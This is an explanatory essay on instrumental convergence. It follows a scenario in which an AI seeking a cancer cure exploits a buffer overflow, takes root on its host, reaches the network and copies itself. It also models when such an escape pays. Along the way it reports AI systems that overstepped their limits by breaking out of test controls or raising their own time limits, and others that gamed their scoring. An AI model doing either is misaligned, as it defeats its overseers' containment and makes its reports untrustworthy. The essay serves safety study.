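# Instrumental convergence and the AI that breaks out of its sandbox to get more computing power

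## What happens in the scenario?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals would give a capable AI system much the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, will converge in this way because the same steps are useful for widely different ends.

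In the scenario, researchers ask an AI system to find a cure for cancer and run it in a closed computing environment. The system works out how its host computer operates, finds a software flaw and uses it to take full control of the machine. It then reaches the network and copies itself onto other computers. It does all this because more computing power would speed up the search for a cure. Parts of this are no longer hypothetical. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a test and broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

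The claim at issue is that the system in the scenario seeks computing power even though nobody programmed it to want any, and that it needs no malice to do so. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, offers an analogy. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have an urge to buy tickets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* includes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about machines. He wrote that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire computational resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

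The claim covers most goals but allows exceptions. Arbital's rough test is to take a large set of goals with short descriptions, work out the best strategy for each, and check whether at least 90 percent of those strategies fall into one class, such as "get more resources". The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary.

### 1. The goal

The researchers instruct the system to cure cancer, without mentioning computers. The system can then rank plans by whether they make a cure more likely or faster.

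The scenario requires an agent that makes and carries out plans, since a program that answers one question and stops has no use for a second machine. The instruction must also leave open how the agent reaches its goal. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. Even with that safeguard, the goal does not rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people for experiments or covering the land with robotic laboratories.

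It is ordinary for a medical project to need more computing power. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a team that uses an AI system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease, and suppose that the team might well approve a plan to rent computers. The cancer scenario differs because the system gets its computing power by breaking out of its sandbox.

### 2. A model of the host computer

The researchers run the system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A program in a sandbox usually cannot reach the computer's files or the network, according to the *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud", which carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. A virtual computer is software that imitates a computer.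 From the inside it looks like an ordinary machine with files and programs, but it runs on a larger physical computer, called the host.

In the second step, the system learns that it is a program running on a computer and that other computers exist. Without this knowledge, it could not connect its goal of curing cancer to getting another computer.

According to Arbital, a system will not treat computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program that achieves more when it runs on more resources. A second route needs less understanding. If programmers add computing power and the system's results improve, training may reinforce whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement, and the system may repeat it. The 2016 entry judged this sort of reasoning to be well beyond the programs of the time, but that judgement is now dated. OpenAI found that during one training run in 2026 its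 agents increasingly inspected network and system settings and probed the limits of the tools they had, though mostly to cheat on tasks.

### 3. The vulnerability and root access

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. The vulnerability in the scenario is a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If more data arrives than the buffer can hold, and the program does not check for this, the excess overwrites the neighbouring memory. Similarly, a long surname on a paper form can run into the box for the date of birth. A clerk would notice the mistake, but a computer continues working with the wrong contents.

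A buffer overflow can have consequences ranging from a crash to an outsider's control of the whole system, according to NIST's definition. The flaw is old and common. IEEE's *Buffer Overflow* traces it to programming languages, such as C and C++, that give programmers direct control over memory without automatically checking that data fits. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI called such flaws "unforgivable defects" in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, saying that manufacturers have long known how to prevent them but many still do not. The scenario would work with any vulnerability that led to the same control.

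That control is called root access. Most programs run with limited permissions and can access only their own files. The administrator's account, called "root" on many computers, has no such limits. Whoever holds it can read or change any file, start or stop any program, and alter the security settings. An AI system with root access on the host is outside the sandbox and controls the machine that was supposed to confine it.

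A virtual computer also has a root account, but root access inside the sandbox gives the system much less control than root access on the host. Researchers may even grant an agent root access inside the sandbox so that it can install software. To reach the host, the system must exploit a flaw in the boundary between sandbox and host. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) pointed out that researchers were still finding such flaws in the leading products for running virtual computers.

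There must be a usable flaw in something the system can reach, and the system must be skilled enough to find it before anyone notices and stops the run. Breaking in must also be better than the other available strategies, not just better than doing nothing, as Arbital cautions. If the system can get more machines by asking the researchers, and a break-in risks a shutdown, asking may serve the same goal better.

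### 4. Network reach

With a network connection, the system can read the medical literature, send messages and, most importantly, contact other computers. Until it has that connection, it can use only one machine, and taking full control of that machine adds only its spare computing power.

Root access does not guarantee an internet connection. Other equipment often enforces the rules about who may send what to the internet, and root access on one computer gives no control over that equipment. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI described an agent that obtained root access on the machine hosting its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet, but the company's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by exploiting flaws in separate software that had its own connection. Without such software within reach, the chain would have ended at step 3.

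### 5. Copies on other machines

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, an enormous list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. A comparatively simple program runs the model by taking in text, calculating with the weights and putting out more text. In self-replication, an AI system installs and starts a working copy of itself on another machine. The weights have to reach that machine too, because the program is useless without them.

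The gain is large because software is easy to copy. Bengio observed in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI system on one computer could in principle replicate itself on any number of others it has access to. A thousand copies could examine a thousand candidate drugs at the same time.

*GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a future model that a user leaves collecting facts about physics for weeks, and that breaks into other machines to run more copies of itself. Steinhardt roughly estimated how much computing power the copies would need. He assumed that the model would use at most 10^14 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), and that humans think at about four tokens a second. One copy running at human speed would then need up to 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and 2,500 copies would need up to 10^18. An H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs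 about 10^15 operations a second, so a thousand of them would be enough. One of the smaller cloud companies already had at least 3,500.

Engineers whom Steinhardt consulted expected a large model to run about a thousand times less efficiently across a network of hijacked home computers, and to take perhaps a second or more per token. At that efficiency, the 2,500 copies would need the raw power of about a million H100s. For the fifth step, the AI therefore needs suitable hardware as well as a way to get into it.

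Smaller models lower that requirement. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) reported on a prototype computer virus built by researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions. The virus ran AI models on the graphics chips of machines it had compromised and used the models to work out how to infect more machines. The researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they did not have to steal any weights.

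### Which computer is "its own"?

The scenario assumes that the AI has its own computer, as it does in some older thought experiments. Babcock and colleagues considered an AI whose program contains a buffer overflow, which would let it run code of its choosing "by thinking certain thoughts". If such an AI took over its host, it would be taking over the machine it runs on.

Most of today's agents depend on at least two sets of machines. One set, servers with specialised chips, holds the weights and runs the model. Another runs the sandbox, where the agent's commands take effect. A controlling program called a harness passes commands from the model to the sandbox and returns the results to the model.

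In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls Claude and its harness the "brain" and the sandboxes and other tools the "hands". Its engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session record in a single container, a sealed-off environment on a server, and later moved the harness out. Under the new design, Claude can start reasoning before any sandbox exists, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. It could not do so if its weights were stored in the sandbox.

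Root access in the sandbox, or even on the machine that hosts it, therefore does not by itself give the agent the model's weights. It gives the agent full control of the environment where it runs commands. To copy itself in the strict sense, the agent would have to break into the servers that run the model, which have different defences. Steinhardt considered a version of his story in which the model takes over its own data centre. He estimated that this would have let it run millions of copies instead of thousands, but he set the idea aside because the safeguards on such servers would make it hard to escape detection.

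An agent might also get more computing power without touching the weights. In Anthropic's earlier design, the container that ran Claude's code also held login credentials, and Anthropic warned that anyone who obtained them could start new sessions and delegate work to those sessions. More instances of the model would then be running, all on Anthropic's servers, where the company could shut them down. Anthropic fixed this by keeping the credentials where code in the sandbox couldn't reach them.

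The distinction disappears when someone runs an open-weight model on the same machine that executes its commands. Root access to that machine includes access to the weights, so the scenario's wording is accurate in that case.

### Where the story comes from

It is not known who first wrote the version with both a cancer cure and a buffer overflow, but its parts appear separately in other works. Steve Omohundro described a chess-playing robot that breaks into other machines in 2008, and Soares used the cancer cure in 2015, without a sandbox or any copying. In a short story by Tracy (2009), a confined AI causes a buffer overflow in a human being by printing a blueprint whose design overwhelms the mind of the engineer who studies it.

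The closest published example opens a paper on containment by Babcock and colleagues. An AI as capable as a very intelligent person learns to play Super Mario Brothers, with a high score as its only objective. It exploits bugs in the game to reach scores that ordinary play could not produce, then finds further flaws and runs code on the host system to raise its score further. There it may discover the internet, the computing resources on it, and other games of Mario with low scores. Babcock and colleagues thought that what it did next "could be harmless, or quite problematic". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a system that knows of a world outside its test would probably seek influence there, for instance through copies of itself on other computers.

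## Why would a harmless goal call for more computing power?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave an early version of the argument. He suggested that an AI system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites the remark as a sign that some people find the idea obvious.

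It is unclear when Minsky first made the point. Longterm Wiki reproduces a passage in which Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalled Minsky saying in a conversation in about 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal. Minsky was already worried about such machines in the early 1980s. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, describes an essay from that time in which he warned that people rarely know exactly what they want. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful.

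The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Finding it did not take all of Earth's resources, but this does not test Minsky's example, which concerned a system that has too little computing power and is able to seize more.

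### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the idea into a general argument. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would steal resources and resist attempts to turn it off. He added, "It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself."

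He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever technique its builders used. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, so such a system has a reason to acquire them. It has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts in the process.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Its score depends on how many games it wins against good players. Theft and injury do not directly lower that score, so they count against a plan only if they lead to fewer wins.

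In this account, several copies may achieve more than one, and losing any one copy matters less if others survive elsewhere. The first benefit depends on how the designers define the goal. If the robot's score counts only games it plays itself, a copy's wins add nothing to it. If the goal is to cure cancer, patients benefit equally whichever copy finds the cure.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but the robot needs no more of an urge than the aeroplane passengers with their tickets. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each drive to a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, then the system should try to get more resources. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but it gives only a reason in favour of getting resources. It leaves out the downsides the attempt might have and whether another plan would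 work better.

### From chess to cancer

In 2012, Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations. He listed survival, keeping its present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Computing power is a resource that also improves reasoning, since an agent can use it to think faster or for longer.

Whether an agent benefits from seeking more resources depends as much on its situation as on its goals. Bostrom accepted that an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may do better to use what it has. An agent may also have little to gain if its rivals are similarly powerful.

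In 2015, *The Value Learning Problem* applied this reasoning to the goal of curing cancer. Soares grants that a system clever enough to find a cure might know that nobody wanted it to steal, but he argues that it could understand what its makers intended without having that as a goal. He compares it to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and see no reason to give up contraceptives.

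The same paper quotes Stuart Russell on why the side effects can be extreme. A system whose goal depends on only some features of the world will often push the others to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly. In the cancer scenario, the goal depends on whether a cure exists, not on who controls the world's computers, so the system is free to change who controls them as much as is useful.

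Soares argues that if researchers forbid particular actions, the system will turn to the nearest plan that the rules still permit. Omohundro had similarly predicted that if people try to stop a system from modifying its own code, it "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". A sandbox is such a barrier if it prevents the system from improving its chance of finding a cure.

### Choosing the plan with the highest expected value

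We can use the standard rule from economics for comparing plans to see when breaking out would be the better one. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected value, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Omohundro defended this rule with an example about travel. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. According to a theorem he cites, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it maximises expected value. But the theorem is about whether preferences are consistent, and an agent can have consistent preferences about almost anything. An agent that always preferred to stay in its sandbox would avoid these losses too.

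Suppose that exactly one of 1,000,000 compounds cures the disease, that each is equally likely to be the cure, and that a computer can recognise it. The system's own machine can test 1,000 compounds before the project ends. If a cure is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the expected value of a plan is the chance that it finds the cure. If the system stays in the sandbox, that chance is 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

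With 500 more machines the system could test 501,000 compounds, which raises the chance to 50.1 percent. To get the machines it has to break out. Let d be the probability that the researchers detect this and end the project before it finds anything. The expected value of breaking out is then (1 − d) × 0.501, and breaking out pays if

(1 − d) × 0.501 > 0.001.

Breaking out gives the system a better chance of a cure than staying in the sandbox as long as d, the probability that the researchers catch it, is below about 0.998. Even if they would catch it 99 times out of 100, breaking out would still give it about a 0.5 percent chance of a cure, five times its chance if it stayed.

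The threshold is so high because the chance of a cure inside the sandbox, p, is tiny compared with the chance with the extra machines, q. Breaking out makes a cure more likely when d is below 1 − p/q. With only one extra machine, the system's chances would double and the threshold would drop to 0.5. If the system's own machine could test 600,000 compounds and the extra machines could cover all the rest, the threshold would be 0.4.

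### Changing the assumptions

A real system might have more than the two choices considered so far. For example, it might be able to ask the researchers for the 500 machines, with a 50 percent chance of getting them. Asking would then have an expected value of 0.5 × 0.501 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.251. If the system must choose between asking and breaking out, it breaks out only when (1 − d) × 0.501 > 0.251, which is true when d is below about 0.499.

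The system might also ask first and break out if the researchers refuse. A refusal leaves it with a 0.1 percent chance on its own machine, so the old threshold of 0.998 applies again. This is the best plan if asking has no downside and does not put the researchers on guard. An honest way to get more computing power therefore protects the researchers only to the extent that the system accepts a refusal, or that they watch it more closely after giving one.

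Suppose instead that the goal itself includes a penalty c for leaving the system's bounds, whether or not anyone notices. If c is measured as a share of the value of a cure, breaking out is worthwhile only if (1 − d) × 0.501 − c > 0.001. With a penalty of 0.5 or more, breaking out is never worthwhile, even with no risk of detection. With a penalty of 0.1, it is still worthwhile for any d below about 0.80.

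To stop the system, c has to be large compared with what the system stands to gain. With 999 extra machines it could test every compound, and c would have to be at least 0.999. The gain would be smaller if even the right compound had only a one in ten chance of getting through trials in patients. This would divide both chances by ten, which leaves the threshold for d at 0.998 but reduces the gain from 0.5 to 0.05. The system would still run almost any risk of detection to get the machines, but a c of 0.05, a twentieth of the value of a cure, would stop it.

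The example also needs a deadline, or a goal that gives more value to an earlier cure. Researchers would have good reason to set such a goal for a disease that kills people every day. Without that time pressure, if the system's own machine tests 1,000 compounds a day and nobody ends the project, it will have tested all of them in less than three years. A system that cared only about finding the cure eventually would gain nothing by breaking out, and any risk of detection would be a reason to stay.

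The goal calls for more machines only if they are also the right way to speed up the work. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists fast serial hardware separately from large quantities of parallel hardware. Five hundred captured computers help with work that divides into independent pieces, such as testing compounds, but much less with a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Better methods can also replace hardware. If the system found a way to rule out 999,000 compounds by theory, its own machine could test the rest.

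The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the system values a cure and nothing else, so theft and disobedience don't in themselves count against a plan. It also requires that the system's own hardware be badly inadequate for the time available, that no permitted plan work nearly as well as the forbidden one, and that the system know it can break out. The exact numbers of compounds and machines make little difference. While these assumptions hold, the risk of detection also matters surprisingly little.

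### A mathematical model of seizing resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into mathematical form. Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones.

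The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the feasible sequence of actions with the highest total value. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including energy, matter and technology. Regions affect each other only through the shared pool of resources. In this model, extra resources never reduce the agent's options, so they never harm it, and they are useful whenever its best plan requires them.

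The theorems concern regions the agent is indifferent to, meaning that every possible state of the region has the same value for the agent. In the cancer scenario, other people's computers could be such a region, while the search for a cure takes place elsewhere.

The proofs use what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that produces new resources and eventually recovers any it needed at first. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and later replaces it. If a cheap lunch exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it uses only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. This result is weak because it shows only that taking the resources does no worse than leaving them, so the agent might do either.

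A stronger theorem adds the condition that the new resources let the agent do better elsewhere. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares only a little about the region. The agent still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to it.

In the worked example, this last comparison is between c and the gain. If nobody could detect the break-out, the gain from the extra machines would be 0.501 − 0.001 = 0.5. The agent would take them unless the state of other people's computers mattered to it at least that much.

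Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, using one unit of energy. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent wants 1s in the first region, where every bit is 0, and doesn't care about the second. If it leaves the second region alone, it must burn two bits in the first to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in the second region, it can change all four in the first and end with four 1s. In general, if there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in the region the agent doesn't care about, every optimal plan burns all of that region's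 bits or all but one.

Even if the agent gives the second region some weight, it still interferes there. It sets some bits to 1 and burns others, and at most one 0 remains. People who lived in that region and had their own ideas about how to arrange it would be unlikely to get their way, whether or not the agent cared about the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept other writers' argument that powerful machines would cooperate with people, because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal, but only as long as trading brings the agent more than taking by force would. They consider that condition reasonable to assume only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In their model, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more resources than it gained. Abundance elsewhere is not enough, contrary to the physicist Frank Tipler's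 suggestion that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave people alone. By the same reasoning, plentiful computers in commercial data centres would not protect a hospital's computers if both were easy to take.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems support the claim that an AI would seek resources in general better than the claim that it would seek computing power in particular, as in the cancer scenario. The agent in their model always finds the best plan, which makes it, in the paper's words, "more or less omniscient". Such an agent has no calculations left to do, so it has no obvious use for a faster computer. The model can represent computing power only in a makeshift way, for example by letting the agent act just once every hundred turns until it acquires a certain resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal an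 incentive to get computing power.

The agent is also outside the universe it acts on. No region contains the machine that runs it, so the model has no natural way to represent the agent breaking out of a sandbox or copying itself to another computer. Each action has one definite result, so the model can't include d, the chance of detection. The theorems describe the best plan but don't show that any real system would find it. Other theorems address whether most goals would lead to seeking resources.

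### Goals that call for less

Some goals, by their nature, don't benefit from more resources. Omohundro mentions the goal of turning oneself off. He calls such goals "perverse" and regards them as irrelevant to most real systems.

Other goals do not extend to the outside world at all. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves the program searches. This is right for ordinary chess programs, which compare only moves on a board and so never evaluate breaking into a computer as an option. The objection has less force against a system that can run commands on a computer and predict their effects, as Omohundro's robot presumably can.

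A goal may also be easy to satisfy. If the system's own machine gives it a 99.9 percent chance of success, then by the earlier formula breaking out is worthwhile only if d is below 0.001, so even a small risk would deter it. Yet a small incentive remains. Bostrom gave the example of an agent that maximises expected value and has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. It could make them and then use more resources to count them repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Similarly, a group of independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on Alpöge's proof, according to Williams, and an agent with unlimited free computers could always run another.

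One way to avoid this is to have the agent accept any plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in 1956 and called it satisficing. How well it works depends on the threshold the designers set. Suppose the system in the worked example accepts any plan with at least a 20 percent chance of a cure. Asking for machines passes, with 25.1 percent, but breaking out also passes if d is no more than about 0.60, and the rule does not favour either plan. If the threshold is 40 percent, asking fails and breaking out can still pass. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that an agent could meet its threshold by building a second, powerful agent that maximises.

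The goal might instead penalize the use of resources. Each extra machine in the example raises the chance of a cure by 0.001. If the penalty for each machine is more than a thousandth of the value of a cure, the system has no incentive to take even one, however easy they are to take. The penalty must also apply to machines that anyone else uses on the system's behalf. Omohundro warned that a system with an aversion to changing its own code might build "proxy agents" to do what it could not do itself, and a system penalized only for its own machines could avoid the penalty similarly. Researchers have proposed several designs that limit goals along these lines.

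A badly specified goal can accidentally remove the incentive to seek more computing power. Omohundro considered a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. Similarly, a system whose goal was to have the entry "cure found" in its records could write the entry itself, without extra machines or a cure. The incentive disappears only if the goal has an upper limit. Arbital describes an AI that values a particular state of its own memory and wants to reproduce it in as much matter as possible. That AI would have abandoned its task but would still have a use for every resource it could reach.

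## How does an AI come to act on its own computer?

An ordinary chess program compares moves on a board, and its calculations don't include the computer it runs on. In the cancer scenario, the system has come to include its host computer's memory, permissions and network connections among the things it can change to get closer to a cure.

### Inside or outside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her.

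AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent developed by Marcus Hutter, is in Alexei's position. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining ones.

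AIXI cannot appear in any of these programs, because no program can carry out its calculation exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that AIXI assumes its way of choosing actions stays the same whatever happens in the environment. It doesn't represent its choices as the output of a machine that someone could switch off or speed up, so it would have no reason to make backup copies or look for a faster processor, much like the all-knowing agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems.

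Like Emmy, real programs depend on their environment for resources, and it can damage them, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. The theory of such agents is incomplete. Wyeth and Hutter examined a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They proved that in a very simple environment, which just repeats the agent's last action back to it, the agent's predictions never settle on the right answer for some sequences of actions. Normalising the probabilities differently solves this for environments without randomness, and the agent might never choose these sequences itself.

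AIXI also can't consider any program that correctly describes an environment containing a second AIXI, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

Language models have acquired some knowledge of their situation without any such theory. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models reasoned about their own circumstances without examples to copy, and mentions that Claude 3 Opus, unprompted, considered whether a search task was a test. By 2026 the leading models could often recognise an evaluation, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how reliably they do so. A model that recognises a test has some notion that people are running and checking it, but that is much less than knowing which computer it runs on and what that computer can reach.

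### From the game to the host

The Super Mario example from Babcock and colleagues starts with a player in Alexei's position and ends with one in Emmy's. To raise its score, the player tries running and jumping, and then everything else the game allows. Some of the effects it finds are bugs, but the player doesn't know what the programmers intended, so it treats bugs as part of the world like anything else. Human players have used bugs in Mario games to create useful objects, skip levels and even run their own code.

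A player that can run code can set the score directly. The game in the example stores the score in 32 bits. One bit records the sign, which leaves 31 for the size of the number, so the largest score is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the player's goal concerns only the number in the game's memory, it has nothing more to gain after setting the score to that maximum.

But the player may receive its score from other software. Researchers usually run old games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Babcock and colleagues mention the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing AI. It copies each score into a wider field before the AI receives it. If that field has 64 bits and one is for the sign, the largest score it can hold is 2^63 − 1, or about 9.2 × 10^18. This is more than four billion times the game's own maximum.

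Nothing inside the game can produce such a score, because the game's field is too small to hold it. The player now has a reason to look for flaws in the emulator and run code on the host. Once it has run code there, it has broken out of a restricted environment twice, and its score has risen enormously each time. An agent that learns from reward would then have good evidence that breaking out raises its reward.

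From the host, the player might reach the internet and other people's games of Mario, but whether those games matter depends on its goal. If the goal covers only its own score, low scores in other games give it no reason to act.

In several Atari games, agents were penalized when their score overflowed. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the score in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over when it passes 1 million, and that the Arcade Learning Environment treated this as a reward of −1 million. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found the same fault in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. An agent that played Asterix almost perfectly appeared to fail whenever its score reached a million.

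*Back to Basics* (2018) describes a search program that trained a neural network to play the game Q\*bert. It made random changes to the network, tried each version in the game and shifted the network towards the versions that scored best. The program found a previously unknown bug that kept the first level going while the score rose rapidly. The game's counter can show at most 99,999 and rolled over many times, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), but the recorded score climbed to nearly a million.

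The search program had no model of itself or of the computer, and it couldn't exploit the bug reliably. In 22 of 30 test runs with slightly different starts, the same network got a low score. Blind search can therefore reach the early stages of the Mario example. Moving to the host by accident is much harder, because the player has to find a flaw in a different program, and nothing in the game rewards it for getting close.

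### An overflow caused by a thought

Alexei can affect the game only through the controller, whereas a program's reasoning itself runs on its computer. In discussing what a secure container must guarantee, Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI made of two components that pass data to each other. If one component contains a buffer overflow, the AI could make the other send data that triggers it. The AI would then be attacking itself without sending anything through its official output channel.

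An AI might be able to run arbitrary code within its own process just by thinking about a number too large for the space that part of its code had set aside for it. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how else an AI could do this, unless its designers had deliberately let it modify itself. They also note that developers often write machine-learning software in languages such as C++, which permit this kind of flaw, and give little thought to security. Even a program without such flaws may be unsafe, since some computations can disturb the hardware and corrupt its memory.

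### Does a program search only the space its designers defined?

The blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside chess. This objection relies on the more general claim that programmers define the options an algorithm searches. If that is right, more computing power would only let a chess program examine more chess moves.

The post accepts that a wider search space would change this. According to the post, people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But in that case the designers supplied the dangerous options themselves. The post also doubts that a fully general search space would be manageable, because it would be infinite in so many dimensions.

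Agents that write and run code have a nearly general search space. Earlier agents based on language models usually chose from a fixed set of tools. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead had the model write each action as a Python program. The system ran the program and returned the result, which the model could use to revise its plan. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also describes code as the interface that turns a model's output into software commands or robot movements. The designers still define what such an agent can do, but that now covers any program the machine will run, which can include programs that inspect the machine or change its settings.

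A program may have effects outside the space it searches, even when that space is narrow. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network that its makers had evolved by repeated selection. It only chose squares on the board and had no representation of memory, but it won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

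Another system in that collection evolved repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

The blog post's argument concerns the search space that designers have in mind, but an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented" (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). In one of the paper's examples, agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulation learned to push ramps through a wall by hitting a corner at just the right angle. In another, researchers trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent could use the network's internal state, and it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. Such tricks usually fail in the real game because they depend on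 errors in the imitation.

These systems found their exploits by trial and error, which works when a lucky action quickly raises the score. In the cancer scenario, the agent takes many steps before it makes any progress towards a cure. It would have to predict that those steps were worth taking, or have learned from other tasks that similar steps tend to help.

Agents that write code can make such predictions, and some have tried to change their own restrictions. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments with almost no sandboxing. When experiments took longer than the researchers allowed, it sometimes tried to raise the time limit instead of speeding up the experiment. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched the system repeatedly until someone intervened. The relaunching could have been an ordinary programming mistake. The attempt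 to raise the limit is better evidence, because it would have removed an obstacle to finishing the task.

Agents can also look at the program that scores them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which models received a list of tasks, but one task file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. The paper also compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. This training, when done on reasoning tasks, raised the rate of such exploits by 32 to 170 percent.

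Some designers deliberately let agents change their own set-up. The agents in *Organon* (2026) could revise how they organised a search, including what information and computing time they gave to the workers that proposed solutions. They made their first revision after a median of four attempts, and never later than the eighth. In seven runs, all the progress came after such revisions. One search went 35 attempts without a new record until the agent changed how it allotted computing time. These agents had permission to make the changes and didn't break out of anything, but they did work on their problems partly by changing how they used their computing time.

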